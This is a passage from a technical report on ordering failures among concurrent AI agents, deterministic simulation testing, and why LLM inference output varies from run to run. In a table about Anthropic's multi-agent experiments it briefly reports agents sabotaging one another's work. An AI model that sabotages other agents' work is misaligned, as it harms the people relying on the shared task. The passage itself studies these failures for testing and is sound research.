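Coding agents leave a public record of their ordinary work in pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting to be merged into a project. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in 2,807 projects. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. This figure overstates how often agents work simultaneously, because a finished pull request may wait for days before anyone reviews it.

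The researchers then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge both changes. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of the 601 usable pairs where both came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of 115 pairs where they came from different products. This difference may not be real. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects and reports conflict rates of 28% and 43%, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.078). Conflicts with a project's main code are also common. Xu and colleagues cite a rate of 27.67% from *AgenticFlict* (2026), a larger dataset in which bigger pull requests were more likely to conflict.

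Most of these conflicts would not arise if the second agent started after the first agent's change was in place. But the version-control software detects the overlap and blocks the merge, so the usual result is delay and extra work. Changes that merge cleanly and then break the program are more dangerous. The renamed function in the earlier example could cause this kind of failure, which the merge tests did not check for.

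Outside coding, *Mind the Gap* reports that 12% of executed agent runs contained an exploitable gap between a check and a later action, and that defences reduced this to 8%. Like the figures for overlapping pull requests, these percentages measure opportunities for failure. The share that become failures depends on how often something changes during the gap, which nobody records in most deployments.

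### What developers report

Studies of bug reports cover a wider range of software, and in all of them ordering problems are a small share. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) sorts 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks by cause. Six (1.5%) were concurrency faults, five in AutoGen and one in CrewAI. In one, AutoGen did not wait for saves of an agent's state to finish, so writes landed out of order. Another 16 bugs (3.9%) were orchestration faults, a category that covers routing, stopping conditions and coordination, and includes some concurrency problems. Counting all 16 as ordering problems would raise the share to 5.4%.

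Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, sorted 1,268 posts and code samples about faulty agents into 11 types of bug, none of which concerns concurrency or ordering. Hangs, which can be a sign of deadlock, made up 0.2% of the bugs on the programming forum Stack Overflow and none of those on GitHub. The researchers would probably have filed any ordering bugs under logic bugs, their largest type, so the lack of a separate category doesn't mean there were none.

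The highest figure comes from Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, who looked only at problems specific to multi-agent systems. They found 944 in 21 projects. Three of their types are relevant:

- Concurrency issues, such as events from parallel agents arriving interleaved. There are at most 40, because that is the size of the second-largest type in the same group.
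- State inconsistency, where agents see different versions of shared data, with 36 reports.
- State loss, where parallel agents' updates go missing. By the same reasoning as for concurrency issues, there are at most 36.

Together these make up no more than 12% of the 944 reports, and some of them will have causes other than order.

All three studies probably undercount ordering failures. A failure that appears once in a thousand runs is hard to report and harder to fix, and Zhang and colleagues included only bugs with a confirmed fix. Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) also note in *LogicHunter* that most framework functions have both a synchronous and an asynchronous version, which adds ways for concurrent work to go wrong. Still, if ordering failures were a leading cause of trouble for today's developers, they would probably make up more of the failures these studies list.

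### Anthropic's multi-agent experiments

In August 2026, Anthropic published a set of experiments with groups of up to 80 agents. Many of the groups coordinated badly, but for several different reasons:

| Experiment | What went wrong | Role of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 agents began building a game at once | 18 chose the same branch name | Probably large: agents that started later could have seen that the name was taken |
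| 80 agents built a game over 12 hours | Two older models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few | Partial: agents working in sequence would conflict less |
| Agents shared a job queue with limited capacity | In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs | Small: the agents overloaded the queue |
| Three agents had to rewrite one program in three different languages | They sabotaged one another's work | Small: order might decide who won, but the goals were incompatible |

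These judgements about order are inferences, because none of the experiments changed only the order of steps. The branch-name case is the most convincing, but even that failure happened partly because identical models make the same choices.

Sharing a workspace did not always cause problems. In another experiment, 45 agents searched for security flaws and compared notes on a shared forum. Those built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. They had little need to coordinate the order of their work because one agent's failure to find a flaw did not undermine what another had found.

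### How many steps have to line up

Rare ordering failures can have simple triggers. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) studied 105 concurrency bugs in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice, four large conventional programs. Controlling the order of steps in just two threads was enough to trigger 96% of the bugs, and controlling the order of at most four memory accesses was enough to trigger 92%.

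*TaxDC* (Leesatapornwongsa, Lukman and colleagues, 2016) is a similar study of 104 distributed-system bugs from Cassandra, Hadoop MapReduce, HBase and ZooKeeper. In nearly two thirds of them, a single message arriving at the wrong moment triggered the failure. But about the same share appeared only alongside a fault such as a crash or a timeout.

If agent failures follow the same pattern, a tester can concentrate on a few key steps and ignore most of the possible orders. The known examples fit this pattern. The lost update on the $100 account needs two agents and two conditions: A reads before B writes, and B reads before A writes. The canary failure also needs two agents and two conditions. Khan's automated search produced examples of all four of his anomalies with two agents, at most two stored values and at most four operations. These failures would still be possible with more agents,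 because the extra agents could do nothing.

These examples are a biased sample. Researchers prefer small examples because they are easier to build and explain, and the older studies drew on bugs that developers had already diagnosed. Agents' failures could also be more complicated than those of threads. An agent may notice a stale value and read it again, so a lasting failure may require a second badly timed event or a particular response from the model. A stale fact can also pass through several agents' summaries before it causes damage. The pattern probably holds for agents that update the same record, but it is much less certain for failures that develop over a long exchange of messages.

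### Whether current designs avoid the problem

This testing may target a problem that designers mostly avoid. Lyu and colleagues describe current systems as running one agent at a time, dividing up what each agent may write, or merging private copies at the end. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends that newcomers start with one lead agent that assigns subtasks. Khan thinks such habits explain why most current systems show no stale generation.

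The objection is fair for many current systems, but the usual reply is that agents will share more as their tasks grow. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that longer tasks will make parallel work too valuable to ignore, and that agents will have to coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. The game-building experiment provides some early evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files, whereas the newer Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes merged.

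More sharing need not mean more failures, because designers can add protection. Khan tested a method that checks, when an agent writes data, whether anything the agent read has changed and, if so, makes the agent try again. In a test with heavy contention, the percentage increase in tokens (the units of text that models process) was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts that the check rejected. At that ratio, rejecting one attempt in ten would increase token use by about 11%, so the increase is modest where conflicts are rare. But the check protects only data in a store that the system controls, and it cannot undo an email or a payment that an agent has already sent.

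## Running agents in a simulated world with controlled time and order

To study an ordering failure, a tester must be able to produce and repeat the order of events that causes it. In an ordinary test run, the tester can't control that order because it depends on the operating system, the network and how fast each model replies. Deterministic simulation replaces all of these with software that the tester controls.

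*Deterministic Simulation Testing* (November 2026), by Unmesh Joshi of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes current practice. Simulated components replace real clocks, networks and storage, and a single-threaded loop drives them all. Joshi argues that this is worth the effort because real components rarely fail cleanly. A program may pause long enough to miss a deadline and then resume as normal, or a disk may take 500 milliseconds to complete a write that normally takes 2. The slow Enactor in the DynamoDB outage had this kind of delay.

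### The event loop

The simulator keeps a queue of pending events, each with the time at which it is due. An event can be an agent's next step, the arrival of a message or the end of a timeout. The core of the method fits in a few lines:

```
random = generator(seed)
clock  = 0
queue  = first step of each agent

while queue is not empty:
    event = remove the earliest event from queue
    clock = event.time
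    new_events = run(event, clock, random)
    add new_events to queue
    if a rule is broken:
        report the seed and stop
```

Running one event usually creates others. For example, when an agent reads a record, the simulator draws a model latency from the random generator, say 4 seconds, and queues the agent's write for that much later. When an agent sends a message, the simulator draws a delay and queues the arrival, unless the draw makes the message lost. Simulated storage is a table in memory, and the simulator also draws how long each read and write takes.

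The simulator runs only one event at a time, so it controls the order of events. Its random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so the same seed gives the same delays, losses and order. If seed 18 leads to a failure, a developer can add more logging and run seed 18 again as often as necessary. This works only if the code gets its time and random numbers solely from the simulator.

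Two events can be due at the same moment, so the queue needs a rule for ties. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes a simulator for planning the hardware that runs language models. The simulator sorts events by time, then priority, then sequence number. This makes ties repeatable, but a tester looking for ordering failures would do better to order tied events randomly, using the run's seed, since a fixed rule always produces the same order. The simulator also gives each of its parts a separate random number generator. With a shared one, an extra draw in the network code would shift every later draw in the run.

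The simulated clock jumps from one event to the next, so six hours in which nothing happens take no time to simulate. The time saved depends on how much of the run is spent waiting.

### One latency changes the balance

In the account example, agent A adds a $20 refund to a balance of $100 and agent B deducts a $30 fee. The table compares two runs. In the first, A starts at 0 seconds and its model takes 4 seconds, while B starts at 5 seconds and its model takes 9 seconds. In the second, A's model takes 6 seconds. Everything else is the same in both runs, and A always writes the balance it read plus $20, while B always writes the balance it read minus $30.

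| A's model takes 4 seconds | A's model takes 6 seconds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s: A reads $100 | 0 s: A reads $100 |
| 4 s: A writes $120 | 5 s: B reads $100 |
| 5 s: B reads $120 | 6 s: A writes $120 |
| 14 s: B writes $90 | 14 s: B writes $70 |

In the second run, A takes two seconds longer, so it writes after B reads and the refund is lost. Changing B's latency would not fix this run. If B's model took less than a second, B would write first and A would then erase the fee. If A took exactly 5 seconds, its write and B's read would be due at the same time, and the tie rule would decide the outcome.

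A live test would have to wait for A's model to reply slowly at the right moment. A simulator can produce that delay by drawing A's latency at random from a range. If it draws uniformly between 2 and 8 seconds, about half of all seeds will produce the failure, and each of those seeds will reproduce it on every run.

### FoundationDB

The best-known early use of the method was in building FoundationDB, a database that runs across many machines. According to Antithesis' *We've built bug-free software. So can you*, the work began in 2009, and the team built a simulation framework before the database itself. *Correct and robust, choose both* quotes the team's recollection that they built the database only in simulation for the first 18 months. Apple bought the company behind it in 2015, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues presented the database at the SIGMOD conference in *FoundationDB* (2021).

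FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes a simulator that runs a whole cluster in a single-threaded process. Developers write the database in Flow, a language made for this purpose, and the same code runs in production. The simulator models the number and type of machines, network packet delivery and disks that fill up. It typically simulates about ten hours of cluster time in one hour.

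The engineers also competed to design failures that would find the hardest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then restores them in a random order. The team says it is especially good at finding problems that appear only in the rarest real cases, which suggests that the order of recovery matters as well as the failure.

FoundationDB's developers run tens of thousands of simulations a night and estimate that the total is equivalent to roughly a trillion CPU-hours. The actual computing time must be far less. Even 50,000 simulations a night for ten years would be about 180 million runs, and each would have to count as about 5,500 CPU-hours to reach a trillion. Most of the estimate probably comes from an allowance for the simulated failures being more intense than real ones.

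The low bug counts reported for FoundationDB come from people with a stake in deterministic simulation. Antithesis, which sells it, claims that users reported only one bug in FoundationDB before the sale to Apple. Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB and co-founded Antithesis, puts the number at "one or two" over FoundationDB's whole history as a company in *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024). These counts leave out bugs that users didn't notice or report, and there is no version of FoundationDB built without a simulator to compare them with.

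Amazon has since adopted the approach for one of its own databases. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) credits FoundationDB with pioneering it and reports much better test coverage than on real infrastructure, because simulated tests are cheaper and faster. The developers first had to make their code fully deterministic, partly by running it under a special thread scheduler.

### TigerBeetle

TigerBeetle is a database for financial transactions that was designed to be deterministic from the start. *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (Bhandari, 2026) describes its simulator, the VOPR. The VOPR runs the real storage code and the real code that keeps the database's copies in agreement, and simulates only the disk, network and time. Bhandari, who writes for the company, claims that minutes in the VOPR cover scenarios that would take months to come up in production.

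The VOPR can check the internal state of each copy of the database during a run, whereas tests from outside can check only what users see. For instance, it can check that a copy enters a certain recovery state only if the VOPR has damaged something. An agent system would benefit from the same kind of check. In Khan's ToolNode experiment, a simulator that checked its rules after every event would have caught the live traffic reaching a missing database.

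Jepsen, an outside group that tests databases by injecting faults into real clusters, also tested TigerBeetle and concluded that the design "does not appear to have compromised" strong serializability, the database's main guarantee. This supports the company's approach, but one sentence about one guarantee is little evidence of how much the simulator contributed.

### Antithesis

Both databases depend on code written for simulation. Antithesis calls this approach generally impractical for systems already in production, because every dependency would have to support simulation. Its own product runs ordinary software inside a deterministic hypervisor, a program that imitates a whole computer and controls everything that would be unpredictable on a real one. Wilson co-founded the company in 2018, according to the podcast SE Radio, and its hypervisor is called the Determinator.

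In *Why Antithesis?* (2026), Hillel Wayne, who works for Antithesis, shows why controlling the order of events is useful. In his example program, two threads each check whether a counter is zero and, if it is, add one. The counter should end at 1, but it ends at 2 if both threads check before either adds. Wayne ran the program 100,000 times without a failure. Another 6 million runs produced 8 failures, or one in 750,000. At that rate, a batch of 100,000 runs would have no failures about 88% of the time. When Wayne repeated the 100,000 runs on two processors instead of one, the program failed twice, so the failure rate also depended on the machine.

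If a tester could pause each thread between the check and the addition, then choose at random which one runs next, they would expect to see the failure in half of all runs. The bug is rare only because normal timing rarely interrupts a thread at that point. Agents interrupt one another far more often, but particular combinations of three or four badly timed steps can still be rare.

### Which parts of an agent system fit

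Most of the software around a language model is conventional, and much of it could run unchanged in a simulator like FoundationDB's.

| Part | In the simulator | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator (the program that starts agents and assigns work) | Real code | Time and random numbers come from the simulator |
| Queues, locks and retries | Real code | Every wait uses the virtual clock |
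| Memory and shared records | Real code if the store can run in the same process, otherwise simulated | Each read and write is a separate event |
| Network | Simulated | Delays and losses follow from the seed |
| Tools that use outside services | Simulated | Each tool keeps its state, so that later reads return earlier writes |
| Language model | No good fit | A stand-in, or live calls that the seed does not control |

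The simulator should treat an agent's reading step, the end of its generation and the effect of each tool call as separate events. If it treats the agent's whole turn as one event, no other agent can act between the read and the write, so the lost update cannot occur. Each gap between events is a scheduling point, where the test can choose which agent or message goes next.

*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) applies the method to an older type of agent, whose behaviour comes from explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. The agents' code must get the time, delays and random numbers from the simulated environment, and must not read the computer's clock or call its sleep function. Since these agents make their decisions in ordinary code, that code can run inside the simulation too.

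The language model usually runs on a provider's servers, where the tester's seed has no effect. Running it locally helps only partly. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) describes a simulation that used a local model, reloaded it between calls, and always took its most likely next piece of text. The outputs repeated exactly within each fixed set-up, but some numerical differences remained between types of hardware.

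The other difficulty is time. A simulator can skip the time a database spends idle, waiting for a timeout, but not the 9 seconds a model might spend computing a reply. If a single-threaded simulator makes live model calls, it has to wait for each reply before going on, so agents that would normally generate at the same time do so one after another. With many agents, the simulated run could take longer than the real one.

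A tester can avoid both problems by replacing the model with a script or saved outputs. A scripted agent is enough to test whether the orchestrator loses an update or the locks cause a deadlock. ToolNode is also ordinary code, so a simulator with scripted tool calls and randomly drawn delays could have exposed its reordering without a model. But a script contains only behaviour its writer thought of, and saved outputs cover only prompts that have come up before.

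### The nearest existing simulators

No agent framework or laboratory appears to have published a simulator in which a single seed controls both the simulated world and the order in which model-driven agents act, though two research platforms come close. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* finds that current testing frameworks offer limited support even for logging or replaying the random parts of a run.

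Meta's *ARE* (2025) simulates a world of apps that several agents can use at once. The apps keep their data in memory, and tool calls, messages and scheduled changes pass through a time-ordered event queue. The environment runs deterministically from a given starting state and seed. Its clock keeps moving while a model generates output, so the environment can change between an agent's read and its write. When an agent calls a tool to wait, the platform stops following real time and jumps from event to event.

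The seed doesn't control the agents, however. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used the platform to compare models in *Gaia2*, and ran every scenario three times to allow for variation. A model's reply time depends on the provider, so the interleaving can change from run to run. The multi-agent tasks also leave little room for conflict, because a main agent sends requests to agents that stand in for apps, and each does its part and reports back.

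*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Apple that runs unmodified agent products, including Claude Code and Codex. The platform gives them a false system time, so their scheduled jobs run on the simulated calendar. Its clock follows real time while an agent is working and jumps ahead when everything is idle. In 100 runs of a test that spans 40 calendar days, the median run took 5.9 hours. The platform saved time by skipping nights and other gaps between tasks, not by speeding up the models.

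The researchers rejected a pure event-to-event clock because it can advance time while an agent is still running a tool. Their compromise works with unmodified software, but real timing still determines the order of steps within a busy period. Scheduled events arrived up to 2 seconds late or early, with a median error of 0.9 seconds. In the account example, only 1 second separates A's write from B's read in the successful run, so errors of that size could change the result. Repeated runs of the same scenario also gave different results about as often as on the original Gaia2 software.

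Jung and colleagues note that scores on their Gaia2 tasks partly reflect the speed of each model's provider. This complicates a benchmark, but an ordering test should vary latency deliberately. A simulator could let the model generate at its own speed and then assign the reply a latency drawn from the random seed. To handle outages and rate limits, Froger and colleagues already pause the simulated clock while the model responds and then move it forward by a suitable amount. A simulator for ordering tests would use the seed to choose that amount, though a live model's text could still differ from run to run.

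The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports rising demand among companies for simulators that stress-test applications written with AI. These simulators test the finished software, which is easier to test than the agents that write it.

### Randomness hidden in libraries

A simulator can control only the sources of randomness its builders know about. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* gives several examples of how hard it is to control a system's randomness. Go, a programming language popular for server software, deliberately randomises the order in which its lightweight threads run, so the company Polar Signals had to compile its program to a single-threaded format and then modify Go itself. Developers of Tokio, a widely used library for the language Rust, attempted a deterministic version but never seem to have fully succeeded.

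Agent frameworks have similar traps. Many are written in Python, where the iteration order of a set of strings can change each time a program starts. If an orchestrator keeps its waiting agents in such a set, it can start them in a different order even with the same seed. However, Python's standard concurrency library, asyncio, runs its tasks in one thread, which makes its event loop easier to replace with a simulated one.

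A simple check can reveal many of these problems. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes drawing an extra random number at the end of every simulation and recording it as a fingerprint. If two runs with the same seed have made different numbers of random draws, their fingerprints will almost certainly differ. The team's determinism checks, which also included inspecting outputs by hand, found one violation, in December 2023. The fingerprint alone would miss a change in order that leaves the number of random draws the same. For agents, comparing the full event logs of two runs would be safer and take little extra effort.

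A hypervisor avoids most of this work because it controls the whole simulated machine, including its libraries. This suits agent systems well, since they often combine a framework, a database and a queue from different suppliers, and nobody is going to rewrite those components. But calls to a hosted model still go outside the simulated machine.

### The cost of simulated tools

Building the simulated tools is probably the largest part of the work. ARE's phone-like environment has 12 apps with 101 tools, and its builders had to fill the apps with consistent contacts, messages and appointments. A company whose agents use a payment service, a ticket system and a cloud provider would need to simulate each one. Moving to a hypervisor doesn't avoid this work, because outside services don't run inside it.

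Alternatively, a language model can simulate the tools. HKU SPACE's *ToolSimulator* describes a framework that does this, partly because fixed responses stop working over several steps. This approach is easy to set up but poor for finding ordering failures, because the simulated tool can also vary between runs. If it returns a balance that doesn't match an earlier write, a tester can't tell whether the simulator made a mistake or the test found the stale read it was looking for. A small ordinary program that stores the balance is more useful here, though less realistic.

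Joshi counts strict coding rules and production cost among the method's trade-offs. The work also continues after the simulator is running. Wilson describes tuning workloads, delays and faults as very labour-intensive, and says it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulator that seems to test a great deal but explores very little. For example, a simulator that gave every model call the same 4-second latency could run all night and try only one order of events.

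A seed that once reproduced a failure may also stop doing so after the code changes, because the change can alter the sequence of random draws. For agents, even a small change to a prompt could have this effect. After finding a failure, a developer should therefore save the order of steps itself, such as "A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes", as a permanent test.

### Behaviour that exists only in the real service

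A simulated service behaves the way its builders believe the real one does. If the real payment service sometimes confirms a refund before the new balance is visible, and nobody on the team knows this, the simulator won't reproduce it. A more common example is a provider's rate limits slowing down one agent but not another, which changes the order of their steps. A simulator without rate limits may never produce that order.

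The simulator can also create failures that the real system could never have. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) examines simulators in which processing each event also moves the timeout clocks forward. A scheduler designed to provoke failures can then change when timeouts expire by choosing which events to process. In an agent system built that way, a lock might expire only because other agents had been busy, and the tester would look for a bug that didn't exist. The event loop above avoids this by giving every event its own time and moving the clock only to the time of the next event.

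Experienced users of simulation check the simulator against reality. Amazon's engineers inject faults into deployed Aurora DSQL systems under load to confirm that they handle failures as they did in simulation. FoundationDB's developers also test on live systems and failing hardware. A team building agents could do the same on a small scale by running a few scenarios against a provider's test environment and comparing each tool's responses with the simulated ones.

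## Why the same agent run does not repeat

A simulator can repeat everything in a run except what the language model writes. If a tester sends a model the same prompt twice, the answers often differ, and everything the agents do afterwards may differ too. This makes it hard for the tester to change only the order of steps. The variation has several causes, some much easier to remove than others.

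### Sampling

At each position in its text, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit yᵢ and the temperature setting is T, its probability is

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be picked. At temperature zero, the software takes that token without random sampling, a method called greedy decoding.

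In principle, sampling is easy to control. A fixed seed produces the same random picks from the same probabilities, and greedy decoding uses no random numbers.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested whether a temperature of zero and a fixed seed are enough to make a model's output repeat. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks with these settings. On college maths questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and its full text was never the same in all ten. On an easier task about following directions, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions and the same text for 46%.

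These models are old now, but the experiment also suggests that the variation comes mainly from the way providers run models. When the researchers ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output repeated exactly. They could not inspect the providers' systems to check this explanation.

### The order of addition

Computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Many models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078, so anything between 1 and the halfway point, about 1.0039, rounds down to 1.

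The table adds the numbers 1, 0.001, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in two ways. It extends an example by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*

| Left to right | In pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1 | 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1 |
| 1 + 0.0016 rounds to 1 | 0.0016 + 0.0027 gives about 0.0043 |
| 1 + 0.0027 rounds to 1 | 1 + 0.0043 rounds to 1.0078 |

The exact sum is 1.0053. When the numbers are added from left to right, rounding removes each small number as it is added to the 1. Adding in pairs combines two of the small numbers first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result.

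Such a difference changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different set-up, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. All the later text then depends on that word.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (the chips that run the models), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model produced different text on different set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in a maths benchmark, but for only 2.2% when it calculated in FP32, a 32-bit format. On a 30-problem competition, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, in BF16, a 16-bit format, and zero in FP32.

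FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. It makes a changed token much less likely but still possible, because the order of addition can still vary.

### Other requests in the same batch

The order of addition changes because a server handles many requests together in a batch, and GPU software divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two processors, which each add a pair of numbers before the two sums are combined. With four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right. With the numbers in the table, the same request would get 1.0078 on a quiet server and 1 on a busy one.

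The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, so one user's output can depend on other users' traffic. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this by sending 1,319 school maths problems to the same server at three levels of load, with greedy decoding. The text from a Qwen model changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For a larger Llama model, the figures were 484 and 16.

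In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then under load, to see how a difference spreads. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and the next difference followed almost at once.

Mixture-of-experts models can vary in another way. Their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts nearly tie, a rounding difference can change which one receives the token. In some designs, each expert also accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so tokens from other requests can use up its capacity. The output then depends on the other requests even with exact arithmetic. The method in *Detent* would not fix this dependence, because it assumes that a request's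 output is mathematically a function of its own input alone.

It is unclear whether mixture-of-experts models vary more in practice. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the text from the Qwen model, which is a mixture-of-experts model, changed more often than the Llama model's. But in a separate set of 26 checks on the server program SGLang, the Qwen model failed five and the Llama model failed nine.

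### What providers promise about seeds

A tester who uses a hosted model can't see the batch or choose the number format. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to repeat an output when a request has the same seed. Each response includes a fingerprint that identifies the model and the server configuration. OpenAI says the fingerprint may change a few times a year because of server updates, and that outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the request and the fingerprint all match.

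Other providers give similar warnings. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed and fingerprint. Anthropic warned in its API documentation that results at temperature zero would not be fully deterministic. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google describes its models' outputs as mostly deterministic.

Some of the controls are also disappearing. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the seed is deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another.

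GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the requirements.

A tester can run a prompt many times in one afternoon to see how much batching makes the answers vary, but a provider's update next month may change all of them. If the provider offers a fingerprint, it can reveal the update, but it doesn't restore the old version.

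### Tools that return changing data

Even if a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, an agent run can change when its tools return different results. A web search may return new pages, and a ticket system gives each new ticket a new number. These results go into the agent's context, so the next prompt is different and the model may respond differently.

A simulated tool can remove this variation if it takes its clock, its identifiers and the order of its search results from the seed. Small details are easy to miss. For example, a real timestamp in a log message makes every prompt that includes the message different.

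### Batch-invariant serving

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab proposed a way to stop the batch from affecting the output. As Gond and colleagues explain, each GPU routine adds in one fixed order for every token, whatever the batch size. Engineers call such a routine batch-invariant. In the four-number example, it would always add in pairs or always add left to right.

Deterministic inference is slower because it cannot switch to the fastest GPU method for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version and 34.35% on average for SGLang's own version. LMSYS also ran prompts 50 times in changing batches. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in the hardest test, while the deterministic mode produced only one distinct output in every test. The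 method also works above temperature zero if each request has its own seed.

Several groups have since tried to reduce the slowdown. The table below compares the delay per generated token with that of an ordinary server. The first two rows and the last come from tests by Xin and colleagues, who developed Detent.

| System | How it keeps outputs the same | Delay compared with an ordinary server |
| --- | --- | --- |
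| SGLang's deterministic mode | Uses one fixed routine for each operation | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Uses one fixed routine for each operation | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| CoRun | Reads each prompt alone and pads batches to a fixed size | About 1.7 times in one example |
| Detent | Fixes only the choices that depend on the batch | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

*LLM-42* generates text in the ordinary way, then recalculates the tokens in fixed-size batches and redoes any that don't match. The overhead depends on how many requests need repeatable output. In SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, a single such request among 11 cut the server's output from 931 to about 415 tokens a second.

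A slowdown matters less in testing than in a product. If a simulator assigns the delays itself, slow generation makes the test take longer but doesn't change the order of events.

The guarantees are still incomplete, however. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is in beta. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of vLLM's repeatable mode and two of SGLang's. On a Llama model, three of the four passed every test. The fourth, from SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating text token by token and reading the same text as part of a prompt. On a Gemma 3 model, all four had mismatches in every type of test, though Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of checked models.

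That comparison matters for agents because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its next prompt. The server may keep its calculations for that text or, if memory runs short, discard them and redo them later. If the new results differ from the originals, the agent's next step can depend on how full the server's memory was.

Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, and they verified its design with computer-checked proofs. Vosti is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

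*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the Thinking Machines routines still give different results on different types of GPU, so a failure found on one machine may not repeat on another. The fully deterministic mode of verl, a training library, also doesn't support agents that work over several turns, according to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*.

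### Four levels of repeatability

Two runs can match more or less closely. The table shows four levels of match, using the example of agent A, which has to add $20 to a balance of $100.

| Level | What matches | Agent A in two runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same bits | Every logit, exactly | The scores for all possible tokens are identical |
| Same tokens | All the text | A writes the same explanation and the same tool call |
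| Same actions | Every tool call and its contents | A writes $120 both times but explains it differently |
| Same outcome | The final result | The balance is right both times, but A reads it twice in one run |

Qin and colleagues define deterministic serving at the strictest level. If two requests have the same prompt and the same initial random state, their logits and tokens must match exactly until the shorter output ends. The definition doesn't require the output to be correct.

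An ordering test needs at least the same actions from run to run, meaning that an agent that has seen the same things must make the same tool calls. Matching outcomes are not enough. In the last row, agent A's extra read gives it another chance to notice a change, so the two runs could react differently to the same unlucky order.

In practice, a tester should aim to reproduce the same tokens. An agent's explanations stay in its context, so a change in wording can lead to a different action later. For agents that write code or send messages, the text is also a large part of the action. The test doesn't need matching bits, but checking for them can reveal a problem before it changes any text.

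When the order of events changes, the agents' outputs may change too, but the response function (the mapping from prompts to outputs) must stay fixed. A model on a batch-invariant server with fixed seeds nearly meets this requirement, even for new prompts. Testers who use a hosted model usually record its outputs instead.

It is safer to calculate each seed from the agent's name and step number than from the order in which requests arrive. If the test gives seed 1 to the first request and seed 2 to the second, changing the order of two agents' requests swaps their seeds, and their outputs could change for that reason alone.

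### How small differences add up

If each step has probability p of repeating, given that all earlier steps did, a run of n steps repeats with probability

pⁿ

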